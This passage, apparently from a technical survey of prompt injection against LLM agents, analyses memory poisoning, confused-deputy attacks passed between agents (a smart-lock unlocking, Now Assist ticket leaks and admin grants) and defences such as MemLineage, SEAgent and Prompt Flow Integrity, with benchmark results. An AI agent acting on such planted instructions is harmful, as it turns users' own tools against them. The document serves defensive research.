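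Still, repeated attempts can make up for a difficult first stage. Suppose a direct attack has a 5 per cent chance of working and the attacker gets one try. In the attack through memory, the page has a 30 per cent chance of getting its text stored. Once stored, the entry has a 5 per cent chance of working in each of fifty independent sessions, which gives it about a 92 per cent chance of working at least once. The overall probability is 0.30 × 0.92, or about 28 per cent. This is more than five times the direct attack's chance, so the five-move route through memory would have the shorter weighted distance.

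The same calculation supports Embrace The Red's advice to review stored memories. If the user deletes the entry after ten sessions instead of fifty, the chance that it has already worked falls from 92 to 40 per cent. But the user has to recognise the entry first, and a plausible false fact is easy to miss.

### MemLineage: keeping the origin with the entry

If memory loses the origin of its contents, one remedy is to store the origin with each entry. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a system of the same name that does this and checks the origin before the agent takes a sensitive action.

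The writer of a memory entry, such as the user or the agent, signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The signature covers the content and its trust label, so changing either without the key invalidates the signature. The system also keeps a log of entries, which makes later tampering detectable. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log instead of erasing the record.

Signatures alone are not enough, because they prove who wrote a text but not where its content came from. An agent that summarises a malicious page will sign the summary with its own key, so the signature will be genuine even though the content came from the page.

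MemLineage therefore also records the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote a new one. These are the new entry's parents. Each parent p has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced the new entry c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external content, so a higher number means more risk. The new entry's level is

trust(c) = max over parents p of { trust(p) if w(p, c) > τ, otherwise 0 }

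where τ is a threshold chosen by the developer. An entry takes the riskiest level among the parents that influenced it strongly enough. If a web page at level 3 leads to a summary, and that summary leads to another, the second summary also gets level 3 as long as both weights are above τ.

When the agent recalls an entry, the software checks the signature and attaches the trust level. A gate in the broker then checks sensitive calls, such as payments, emails and code execution. It can refuse a call that relies on untrusted memory, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the model try again. It can also replace a suspicious argument with one from a trusted source, such as the payee on an authenticated bill. The agent may still use untrusted memories to answer ordinary questions.

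Ouyang and Hou first tested three scripted attacks. In the first, the memory entry came from a writer without a registered key. In the second, it entered through a normal write under the agent's key. In the third, the agent produced the entry by summarising untrusted text.

| Defence | Unregistered writer | Normal write | Agent's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
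| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The scripts fixed the attacker's behaviour and no language model affected the outcome, so this test confirms that the software applies its rules correctly but doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

They also ran a two-session test with real models. In the first session, the agent summarised an external document into memory, and in the second it recalled only the summary. With no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unwanted call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model made the call, but the samples are small, so the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.3-Codex still runs up to 16 per cent. GPT-5.2 never made the call, even without a defence.

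A further test added the gate to six banking cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, using an agent set up to trust instructions in tool results. The attacks succeeded in all six cases without the gate and in none with it. The agent completed 2 of the 6 legitimate tasks when the bad calls were refused, the same as with no defence, and 4 when the bad arguments were replaced. The replacement values came from the benchmark's correct answers, whereas a real bank agent would need an authenticated source for them. AgentDojo also has no memory between sessions, so these cases tested the gate but not the record of parents.

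The overhead is small compared with a language model call, which typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Writing an entry took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight recalled entries took 0.72. But these timings exclude estimating the weights with a second language model, which requires an extra call for every write. The method with the lowest overhead avoids that call by giving every entry in the context a weight of 1.

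### What MemLineage has to trust

MemLineage works only if no one has tampered with the computer running the agent, the secret keys or the model's weights, and if content has the correct label when it first arrives. If the harness records a pre-filled link as the user's own message, MemLineage will sign and preserve the wrong label.

The record of parents must be complete as well. By default, an entry counts as trusted if it has no recorded parent above the threshold. In one test, an agent stored a derived entry without declaring its untrusted parent, and the unwanted action went ahead. In another, the action went ahead because the untrusted parent's weight was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30.

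Repeated summaries can also remove the label. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights started at 0.9 and fell by 30 per cent with each summary. The fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.30 the system drops the label at that point, even though the attacker's idea may have survived. A higher threshold makes the system less strict because it drops the label sooner.

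A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents. It blocks the attack with the undeclared parent, but it also blocks a legitimate reminder that the user stored directly, unless the user confirms it again.

MemLineage is not designed to stop attacks that finish within a single session and never enter memory, so it is useful only alongside a defence against such attacks.

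### When a summary mixes trusted and untrusted entries

Suppose an agent summarises two entries about a supplier, one written by the user with the supplier's bank account and one from a web page with a different account. MemLineage attaches one trust level to the whole summary. If the web page's weight is above the threshold, the summary is untrusted and can't justify a payment, even to the correct account. If the weight is below it, the summary is trusted, including anything that came from the page.

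Giving every parent full weight avoids the second mistake but makes the first more common. Suppose 5 per cent of the original entries are external and each summary draws on eight entries at random. About 34 per cent of the summaries will have at least one untrusted parent. If the agent then summarises those summaries in groups of eight, about 96 per cent of the results will be untrusted. The gate would soon refuse almost every sensitive action that relied on memory, and users would be strongly tempted to turn it off.

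Checking the source of each argument can reduce this loss. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted text appeared together. A gate that evaluated the context as a whole blocked all 13, while one that checked each argument separately allowed 9 and kept the attacker's values out of all 13. For example, the second gate would pay the account on a trusted bill even if an untrusted note was in the context.

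Checking a summary against the original memory entries works best for facts. A developer could keep those entries and look up an account number there before each payment, instead of relying on the summary. A preference or a procedure is harder to trace, because the summariser may have combined the user's wish for quick payments with a stranger's suggestion to skip a check, and the resulting sentence may match neither original. For preferences and procedures, it is safer to keep entries from different sources apart, or to have the user confirm the combined version before the agent can act on it.

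## Requests passed from one agent to another

Delegation carries an outsider's text from one agent to another, much as memory carries it from one session to the next. Many systems divide their work among several agents, each with its own instructions, context and tools. One may search the web, another manage a calendar and a third make payments. When an agent needs a tool it doesn't have, it writes a request in ordinary language, and the harness puts the request in the context of an agent that has the tool.

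This division of labour can support least privilege, because an agent that only searches the web can't make payments. But it works only if the payment agent is careful about whose requests it carries out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Similarly, a clerk who can't sign cheques may get one signed by slipping it into the pile that the manager signs every Friday.

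*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy formally. Let Priv(X) be the set of privileges that X holds, each written as a pair (o, r) of an object and a right over it. A confused deputy occurs when a user U sends a request to a deputy D, the request causes D to exercise (o, r), and

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

When another agent passes requests to D, the outsider's text can reach D inside that agent's message, which D has more reason to trust than text received directly from the outsider, such as an email.

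The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering two graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can flow. A request from a search agent to a payment agent belongs in both. The first graph shows a user's assistant asking a helper to do a job, with everyone involved trusted, while the second shows that the request can carry content from any web page the search agent has read. PED is a distance in the second kind of graph.

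### A web search that unlocked a door

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the problem in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents run side by side like apps on an operating system. In their scenario, a smart-lock agent has a tool that unlocks the doors of a house. The user installs a third-party web browser app that comes with a search agent and a web search tool. The search agent's developer has hidden an instruction in its system prompt to have the front door unlocked before each search.

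When the user searched for something, the search agent broadcast this request to all the other agents, and the smart-lock agent unlocked the door. The search agent had no access to the unlocking tool. The broker allowed the call because the smart-lock agent was permitted to unlock doors. No check compared the call with the user's own request, which was only for a web search.

The attack doesn't require a malicious developer. In another version, the search agent was honest and the instruction was in content that it retrieved. The route was:

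web page → search agent's context → smart-lock agent's context → broker → door unlocked

This has four edges, one more than the usual route through a single agent. If the search agent's developer is the attacker, the system prompt takes the place of the web page and the count is the same. Every further handover adds an edge, so a route with k handovers has 3 + k edges. (Some harnesses send messages through a tool call, and an analyst could then add a node for the broker at each handover. The convention here counts a handover as one move.)

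PED is 4 only if the search agent can't do anything privileged by itself. As with tools, PED doesn't depend on the number of routes. Suppose five agents read outside text and four others have privileged tools. If every agent can message every other, there are 5 × 4 = 20 routes with one handover. If the developer allows only three of those pairs to communicate, there are three such routes, but PED is still 4.

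Ji and colleagues also got the attack to work in the standard version of AutoGen and in AIOS-MetaGPT, where an agent sends its message to a chosen recipient instead of broadcasting it. They present these as proofs of concept and give no success rates. Still, the results suggest that the fault isn't limited to one framework or to broadcasting.

### Help-desk tickets in Now Assist

Now Assist, which adds AI agents to ServiceNow's commercial software for running help desks and other internal services, had the same weakness. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that text left by one user could lead these agents to recruit other agents and act with another user's rights. Aaron Costello, who then led security research at AppOmni, had found the problem earlier that year.

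In the original report, published by AppOmni, Costello describes a test with two ready-made agents that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and update records, including tickets. Costello also set up an ordinary user account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and used it to create a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator had the first agent work on that ticket, the agents copied the description of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

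In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role. When the system could send email, he also got agents to send the contents of records to outsiders.

Nobody had connected the two agents deliberately. Three defaults did it:

| Default setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| The language model supports agent discovery | The system can look for another agent when one can't finish a task |
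| Agents deployed to the same channel join one team | They can call on each other |
| Newly published agents are discoverable | The search can find them |

Unless the customer configures them otherwise, the agents run with the rights of the person who started the conversation. Both agents in the test therefore had the administrator's rights. The ticket-reading agent lacked only a tool for changing records, which the second agent had. In the smart home, by contrast, the search agent had no right to open the door.

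The route to the changed record has four edges:

ticket → first agent's context → second agent's context → broker → record updated

The complete leak crosses seven edges if the second agent does both the reading and the writing. Reading the confidential ticket takes four, and putting the text back in the context, proposing the update and carrying it out takes three more. If the first agent can open the confidential ticket with its own reading tool, a privileged read is three edges from the source, and PED is 3.

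ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello took a similar view of the cause, telling The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow's answer describes the software fairly, but it leaves customers to discover a risk that the default settings created. According to AppOmni, users often don't realise that the system has put their agents in the same team.

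AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, because on 19 November it announced a product to protect Now Assist agents (AppOmni, 2025). Its account describes tests in one researcher's own set-up and gives no success rate. But ServiceNow accepted that the agents behave this way, so the mechanism is not in dispute.

Costello advises customers to require human approval for tools that can send email or read and change records, and to divide agents into teams that each have one job. Customers should also leave off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. It is off by default. Finally, they should monitor what the agents do and say to each other. For the tested pair of agents, assuming that the first one can't change records, the main options compare as follows:

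| Configuration | Edges to a changed record | Moves in the complete leak |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 4 | 7 |
| Approval for each use of the record tools | 5 | 9 |
| The two agents in separate teams | no route | no route |

Putting the agents in separate teams closes the route, but it also stops the ticket-reading agent from getting help with legitimate work, which is what agent discovery is for. If approvals are required instead, the administrator has to read two more requests for each such task. An administrator who notices that one ticket's text is going into another will stop the leak, but help desks update tickets routinely, so the request may not stand out.

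### What happens to the label

Models learn to give instructions in tool results less weight than those in a user's messages, so they depend on the harness to label each text correctly. When one agent delegates a task to another, the harness builds a new context for the second agent and must choose how to label the request. If it labels the request as a user's message, the second model can't tell if some of the text came from a web page.

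*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding-agent harnesses and found that text that mostly failed as tool output succeeded once delegation presented it as a user's message.

The longer path therefore had fewer effective barriers. On the direct route, the model's learned distrust of tool results was a barrier between the text and the action. Delegation added a second route with one more edge but without that barrier. This made the system easier to attack, but PED stayed at 3 because the first agent could still run commands itself. If the first agent had had no privileged tools of its own, PED would have been 4 and the easier route would still have been open.

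Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model acts on planted text in 2 per cent of cases when the text is labelled as a tool result. Suppose also that a first agent passes such text on in 50 per cent of cases, and a second agent acts on it in 90 per cent when it is labelled as a user's message. The probabilities and weighted distances are:

| Route | Edges | Probability of success | Weighted distance |
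|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Through a second agent | 4 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.80 |

The probability of passing from a context to the broker thus depends on the label as well as the model. A developer who has measured a model's resistance to injected tool results can't use that figure for requests from other agents, and would need to test the second agent with requests labelled exactly as the harness labels them.

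A handover doesn't always help the attacker. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline in which a Researcher agent passes a summary to a Validator, which decides whether an Executor may act. In one attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The Validator had no information about where the summary came from, yet it approved none of the unsafe tasks. The forged approval also led it to block about half of the legitimate ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the Validator's job was to judge requests, whereas a coding agent's job is to carry out the tasks it receives.

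### Carrying the requester's identity

One remedy is to send the original requester's identity along with every request, so that the last agent's broker can check that person's rights. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires this in systems with several agents, with cryptographic evidence at every handover that traces the agent's authority back to a human who granted it.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) gives conditions under which this would rule out confused deputies altogether. Every request starts with a fixed set of privileges, C₀, at a gate that no agent controls. Everything the request causes must belong to its recorded lineage, and the agents that carry out the work must have no authority of their own outside such lineages. The paper proves that no effect of the request can then exceed C₀. If C₀ contains only privileges that the requester U already has, so that

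C₀ ⊆ Priv(U)

then no agent can use a privilege on U's behalf that U lacks. The idea is close to Hardy's capabilities, since authority arrives with the request instead of waiting in the deputy.

This has a substantial drawback, because many useful services have rights that their users don't. An employee who is locked out can ask a help-desk agent for a new password, although she has no right to change accounts herself. Hardy's compiler likewise had to write its statistics to a directory that customers had no right to change. Under the strict rule, someone would have to grant the missing right at the start of each request and decide how far it extends.

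The result also depends on who counts as U. In the Now Assist test, the administrator started the conversation and had every right that the agents used. If U is the administrator, there was no confused deputy, and the attack would have passed a check of the requester's identity at every step. If U is the person who wrote the ticket, it was a clear case of a confused deputy. Carrying the requester's identity protects against a requester who lacks rights, such as an untrusted search agent acting for itself, but not against a stranger whose text steers someone else's request.

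The identity attached to a request can also change as agents pass it on. By default, a ServiceNow agent runs as the "dynamic user", meaning whoever or whatever invoked it, but a customer can configure it to run as an "AI user", a separate account with its own fixed roles. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, each component checks the identity of the component directly before it in the chain. If that component is an agent running as an AI user, the check uses the AI user's identity, not that of the employee who made the request.

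### Giving each agent less than the last

Another approach is to narrow the permissions at each handover. Surapani and colleagues consider this a property of any well-formed system: authority may shrink as it passes down the chain, but it should not grow. ServiceNow offers it under the name role masking. A customer sets a list of approved roles for an agent, and ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains that the agent gets only the roles that are both on the list and held by whoever invoked it. If the invoker has roles R and the approved lists of two successive agents are M₁ and M₂, the second agent gets

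R ∩ M₁ ∩ M₂

Suppose the administrator in the ticket example can read tickets, edit tickets and manage accounts. The customer approves only reading for the first agent, and reading and editing for the second. If the second agent inherits its roles through the first, it can only read, so it can't copy anything into the attacker's ticket or make a legitimate correction that the first agent asks for. If the system instead invokes the second agent directly for the administrator, that agent can read and edit tickets, and the leak succeeds. In both arrangements, neither agent can manage accounts, so a planted ticket could no longer lead them to make someone an administrator.

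The narrowing doesn't apply when an agent runs as an AI user. The agent then has all of that account's roles, even if the person who invoked it has fewer, and later agents in the chain start from the larger set. ServiceNow allows this because some tasks need rights that the invoking user doesn't have and would otherwise fail.

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* warns that a workflow won't run unless the invoker satisfies the access rules of every agent and tool assigned to it, including those the task doesn't need. One restricted tool can therefore block a whole workflow for most employees. Administrators may then be tempted to loosen the rule or run the workflow under a more powerful account.

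Newly activated ServiceNow systems now refuse access to any agent that has no access rule, but customers who upgrade an existing system have to opt in to this setting. According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an agentic workflow*, role masking is compulsory for dynamic users, but administrators with the right access can override it.

Permissions that were correct when one agent handed a task to another may later become wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that withdrawing a permission during a long task has to interrupt the agents already at work, which a check at the start of the task can't do. It also warns of orphaned agents, which keep running after the operator has shut down their supervising agent.

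### Approval by an agent is not permission

Safin and colleagues tested what happens when an agent in the middle of the chain fails completely. They replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. The Executor could change a database of 1,000 email records. They ran a set of 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, through the pipeline three times. Without further checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe task.

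They then added two checks in front of the database. The first required a signed, single-use token tied to the task. The second checked the proposed action against a separate policy, without relying on the Validator's decision. With both in place, none of the unsafe tasks went ahead, although the Validator still approved them.

The researchers also tested the checks separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy alone stopped every attack, but the token alone made no difference because the attacker could sign forged approvals. A valid signature shows only which key approved a request. Tokens should still help when the attacker doesn't have the key, but the experiment did not measure this.

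The perfect score is weak evidence that such a policy is easy to write, because the main version was a copy of the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe. The researchers repeated the test with a short list of permitted actions that they had written without using the labels, but it happened to agree with the labels on all 60 tasks. Safe and unsafe actions are harder to separate in real work. For example, the policy checks only the action and what it affects, so it would allow an agent to update a ticket whether the administrator or a planted ticket had prompted the update.

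For the forged approval in a document, which had made the Validator so suspicious, Safin and colleagues added a filter between the Researcher and the Validator. The filter was another call to the same language model, with instructions to remove claims that someone had already approved the task. The results with both checks switched on were:

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
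| Legitimate tasks blocked | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Unsafe tasks the Validator approved | 0% | 4.2% |
| Unsafe tasks carried out | 0% | 0% |

The filter made the pipeline usable again but made the Validator slightly less strict. The 4.2 per cent is three approvals in 72 trials, and the policy stopped all three. The researchers treat the filter as a way to keep the pipeline usable, not as a defence. All the agents that used a language model ran on the same one, so other models might be more or less strict.

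### Keeping the origin with the message

The remaining remedy is for the harness to label which passages of a request came from the user and which from a web page or ticket, and to pass these labels to the second agent's broker with the message. MemLineage does something similar for memory. In the Now Assist test, neither the administrator's identity nor a list of roles could show that a user without access to the confidential ticket had prompted the copying, but such labels would have.

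As with memory, the record of where a request came from has to be passed separately from the message text, because anyone can write that the user approved the request. The first agent's message may also combine text from several sources, as a summary of memories can. The cautious choice is to treat the whole message as untrusted whenever the first agent has read any outside content.

A rule that stops agents from acting on any request containing untrusted data would block much of the work that people delegate. Suppose a user asks a search agent to find a hotel and a booking agent to reserve a room there. The hotel's name and price come from a web page, so the booking agent would have to refuse or ask the user. A more precise rule would let the web page supply the name and price, but only the user could authorize a booking and set its maximum price. The search agent could then send its findings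 in fixed fields instead of free text, which leaves less room for injected instructions. But a field can still contain a false price or the wrong hotel, and the search agent would have nowhere to report that the hotel is closed for repairs.

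## Two designs that block the path: SEAgent and Prompt Flow Integrity

A label showing where text came from protects users only if software acts on it before a tool runs. Two research designs build this step into the harness. Kim and colleagues proposed Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) in March 2025, and Ji and colleagues proposed SEAgent in January 2026. Both teams accept that a model may follow instructions in untrusted text, so they have ordinary code decide whether to allow a sensitive call. SEAgent lets untrusted text into the model's context and then limits the calls that can follow, while PFI keeps the text away from any model that can make sensitive calls.

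A smart home example shows how each design works. The home's agent can read messages from guests and open the front door. The owner asks it to "read my messages and tell me what guests want", but one guest has left a message telling the agent to open the door.

### SEAgent: rules about what the agent has already read

Before the agent runs, the developer labels each tool. The labels below are the ones that Ji and colleagues gave to two similar tools in their tests, one that fetches text messages and one that opens a smart lock:

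| Label | Possible values | Message reader | Door opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | External | Physical |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | High | High |
| Integrity of the result | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |
| Privacy of the result | General, personal | Personal | General |

Databases get labels for integrity and privacy, while agents get an integrity label, which lets a developer mark an agent from an unknown author as unfiltered.

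SEAgent draws a graph while the agent works. The owner's request adds an arrow from the owner to the agent. When the agent calls the message reader, SEAgent adds a node for that call, and when the messages come back, it adds an arrow from the message reader to the agent. Suppose the model now follows the guest's instruction and proposes opening the door. Before the tool runs, SEAgent finds this path in the graph:

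message reader → agent → door opener

SEAgent compares the path with a list of rules. Each rule has a pattern of nodes, a condition on their labels and an outcome, which is to allow the call, block it or ask the user. One rule blocks a call if an earlier tool on the path was external and returned unfiltered text, and the new call writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The call to the door opener meets that condition, so SEAgent blocks it and warns the owner. The agent can still tell her what the guests want, because answering requires no tool.

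The rule checks only whether the agent had read the message before the call, not whether the message caused the call. This makes the rule hard to evade with clever wording, but whether it applies depends on how the tools are labeled. If the messages are stored on a device in the house, a developer could reasonably label the message reader as local, and the rule would no longer match. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so the door would open.

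At the end of each round, when the agent has answered and has no more calls to make, SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context. If it kept both, it would flag a harmless request in the afternoon because of a web search that morning. If it cleared only the graph, it would miss attacks like the one on Gemini's memory, in which the planted text took effect when the user sent the next message.

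The agent still needs to remember things, so SEAgent stores every user request and tool result with a number and its origin. When a new request arrives, a separate language model picks the numbers of the entries that the request needs, but it can't rewrite the entries. SEAgent copies them into the new context and redraws their arrows. If the owner says "open the door for him", the agent needs the guest's message to know who "he" is, so the arrow from the message reader returns and SEAgent blocks the call. If she says "open the front door" and the separate model picks no old entries, the door opens. SEAgent stores only the originals, so it doesn't have to carry a label through a chain of summaries as MemLineage did.

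SEAgent also draws messages between agents as arrows. When a third-party search agent sent the smart-lock agent a request to open the door, this let SEAgent find the path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the door. Another rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity if the path to it starts with an unfiltered agent.

The printed algorithm leaves it unclear whether one SEAgent rule can cover chains of different lengths. The rules use a wildcard for whatever lies between the source and the tool, and in one worked example SEAgent blocks an instruction that passes through two agents. But the algorithm compares each pattern only with paths that have the same number of nodes, so software that followed it literally would need a separate rule for each length of chain.

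### Prompt Flow Integrity: keeping the text out of sight

Kim and colleagues split the agent in two. The trusted agent has full access to the user's tools but reads only trusted text. The untrusted agent reads outside text but has no tools by default.

The owner's request goes to the trusted agent, which calls the message reader. The software puts the messages in a table and gives the trusted agent only a placeholder, called a data ID, so the trusted agent can't read them. To find out what the guests want, it starts the untrusted agent, passes it the placeholder and specifies the form of the answer, such as one line of text per guest. The untrusted agent reads the messages. The planted instruction may mislead it, but it can't open the door. The software stores the untrusted agent's answer under a new placeholder, which the trusted agent puts in its reply to the owner.

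The software asks the owner for approval before it swaps in the real text. Kim and colleagues treat the final answer as a privileged operation because a stranger's text in it could contain a false claim or a phishing link, so even this harmless request produces an alert by default. The alert shows the text, its source and its destination.

PFI raises the same kind of alert when the trusted agent uses a placeholder as an argument in a sensitive call. Suppose the owner says, "Give my daughter access to the house. Her ID is in the latest message." The trusted agent can plan the calls without seeing the ID, but the owner must approve the ID before the software uses it.

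Ji and colleagues tested such a request on CaMeL, which lacks this check. CaMeL fixes the order of its tool calls from the user's request alone, before any model reads outside text. In the test, an attacker added text to the message to substitute a different ID. CaMeL made the planned calls in the planned order and gave the attacker access.

The software also raises an alert for requests such as "do whatever the message asks", which require the trusted agent to treat the text as instructions, not just as data. If the owner approves, the software puts the full text into the trusted agent's context, and from then on the guest's words can influence how the agent uses every tool the owner has.

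PFI can trust one source and distrust another even when the same tool fetched both, such as an email from a colleague and one from a stranger. SEAgent has to give both emails the same label because it labels the tool. When an alert appears, PFI users can choose to trust that source once, always or never. An owner who chooses "always" for a guest's messages removes the placeholder from all later ones, so a single careless choice can undo the protection.

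### One door, reachable and blocked

The same door opener is available in some requests and not in others:

| Owner's request | SEAgent | PFI |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the front door" | Door opens | Door opens |
| "Read my messages and tell me what guests want" | Owner gets the summary; SEAgent blocks any call to open the door | Owner approves the summary; the agent reading the messages can't open the door |
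| "Give my daughter access. Her ID is in the latest message" | SEAgent blocks the call | Owner checks the ID |
| "Do whatever the message asks" | SEAgent blocks the call if it would open the door | Owner decides whether to trust the text |

A fixed graph can't represent this table. In an unprotected agent, the guest's message is three edges from the open door, so PED is 3. SEAgent leaves every tool in place. If the analyst keeps the edge from the context to the broker, PED is still 3, as if SEAgent weren't there. Removing the edge makes PED infinite, but the graph then also shows that the owner can't open her own door.

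One solution is to draw two contexts, one for rounds in which the agent has read a guest's message and one for rounds in which it hasn't. Only the second context has a route to the door, and no arrow leads from the message to that context. The graph then correctly shows an infinite distance from the message to the door. But it grows quickly, because each source that the rules treat separately doubles the number of contexts. Five such sources would need 2⁵ = 32 contexts.

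PFI is easier to draw because it already has two contexts. These are the routes for the last two requests in the table:

message → untrusted context → broker → owner's approval → access granted

message → untrusted context → owner's approval → trusted context → broker → door opened

The two paths have four and five edges, but neither exists when the owner asks only for a summary. The distance therefore depends on what the user has asked for, which the formula for PED does not include.

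SEAgent would also leave the GitHub attack's PED at 3, although it would block the pull request that published the owner's salary. The rule would apply because a public issue is external, unfiltered text, but it covers only writing and executing, so the agent could still read the private data. The rule would also block a legitimate pull request that fixed the bug described in the issue, and fixing such bugs is the main reason to give an agent both tools.

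### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Both teams tested their designs on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel agency. An agent carries out ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, then repeats them with an attacker's instructions planted in the tool results. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. Ji and colleagues also used InjecAgent, in which planted text instructs the agent to use a harmful tool or to steal private data and email it to the attacker. They added a version with the text planted in a database the agent searches.

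Their comparison included IsolateGPT, an older design in which a central model (the hub) plans the work and a separate model (a spoke) handles each app. IsolateGPT flags any call that isn't in the hub's plan. These are the attack success rates:

| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful tool | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
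| InjecAgent, poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% through the hub, 3–6% through a spoke | 0% |
| AgentDojo, overall | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

On InjecAgent, SEAgent's rules intervened about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. In the data theft tests, for example, they intervened in 44 to 50 per cent of cases. Evidently the model, which the main text doesn't name, was no better at resisting the planted text, and the rules stopped the attacks. There is no large benchmark for attacks through other agents, so Ji and colleagues offer only a worked example of those.

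To find out what SEAgent costs in ordinary use, they turned to API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks without attacks. Correctness here means the share of tool calls and arguments that match the reference answer, and a false alarm is a harmless task that the defence flags as an attack:

| Tools in the task | Correct, no defence | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAgent |
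|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

Ji and colleagues summarise IsolateGPT's results as a drop in task success of up to 34 per cent and a false alarm rate of up to 20 per cent. The 34 per cent figure is the gap between IsolateGPT and SEAgent on tasks with two tools. IsolateGPT's success rate was 42 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. The 20 per cent figure is 18.3 per cent rounded up.

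SEAgent's memory was off in that test. With it on, average correctness was 68.3 per cent, compared with 73.0 for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues reasonably call this difference modest, but on tasks with two tools, correctness fell from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent. They also ran longer tasks with several agents, where SEAgent used about a third fewer tokens and completed slightly more of the work. They ran these tasks without labels or rule enforcement, so the results show that the memory works but not how often the rules would interrupt a team of agents.

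Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models, all from 2024. They changed 10 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks so that more of them relied on text an outsider could write, such as customer reviews. They also added 97 data injection attacks, such as false information and phishing links. They counted a task as attacked if any of the attacks on it succeeded:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PFI | Tasks attacked, no defence | Tasks attacked, PFI |
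|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 61.9% | 81.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.9% | 48.5% | 63.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.9% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 0% |

PFI prevented every attack but lowered the task completion rate by 15 to 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that failed only with PFI and found that in about three quarters of them the trusted agent had mishandled outside data, most often by misusing a placeholder. Newer models may handle placeholders better, or developers could train models to do so. PFI also took 63 per cent longer per task on AgentDojo and used 91 per cent more tokens. On a smaller set of 19 file-handling tasks, it again prevented every attack but took more than three times as long.

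The tests behind the zeros in the last column counted an alert as a stopped attack. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An unprotected agent that asked the user about every call would also have scored 0 per cent, with 4.11 alerts per task. PFI therefore asked the user 64 per cent less often for the same score. The tests had no real users, so they can't show how many attacks would succeed if someone got used to clicking "approve". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the knowledge to decide, or may approve for convenience.

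They also report no false alarms, but this follows from their definition, which counts an alert as false only if the text was trusted or the operation wasn't privileged. An alert to the owner of the smart home about a guest who wants more towels therefore counts as correct.

On AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues report that 0.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT, while Kim and colleagues found that 72 per cent of tasks were open to attack. The papers nearly agree on unprotected agents using GPT-4o, where 39.1 and 39.4 per cent of planted instructions worked. Kim and colleagues' figure for IsolateGPT is probably higher because they added data injection attacks, which it was never designed to stop, and counted tasks instead of attempts. Each team may also have set it up differently. Success rates on AgentDojo are hard to interpret without these details.

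### Who wrote the rules

Ji and colleagues wrote SEAgent's four rules themselves, with the attacks in mind. One rule blocks the email-sending tool after the agent has read sensitive personal data, and emailing the stolen data is the last step in InjecAgent's data-theft attacks. Given the labels they assigned to AgentDojo's tools, the same rule would also stop an agent from reading someone's inbox and then sending a reply in the same round. They measured only the attacks in AgentDojo, so it is unknown how many of its ordinary tasks the rule would prevent.

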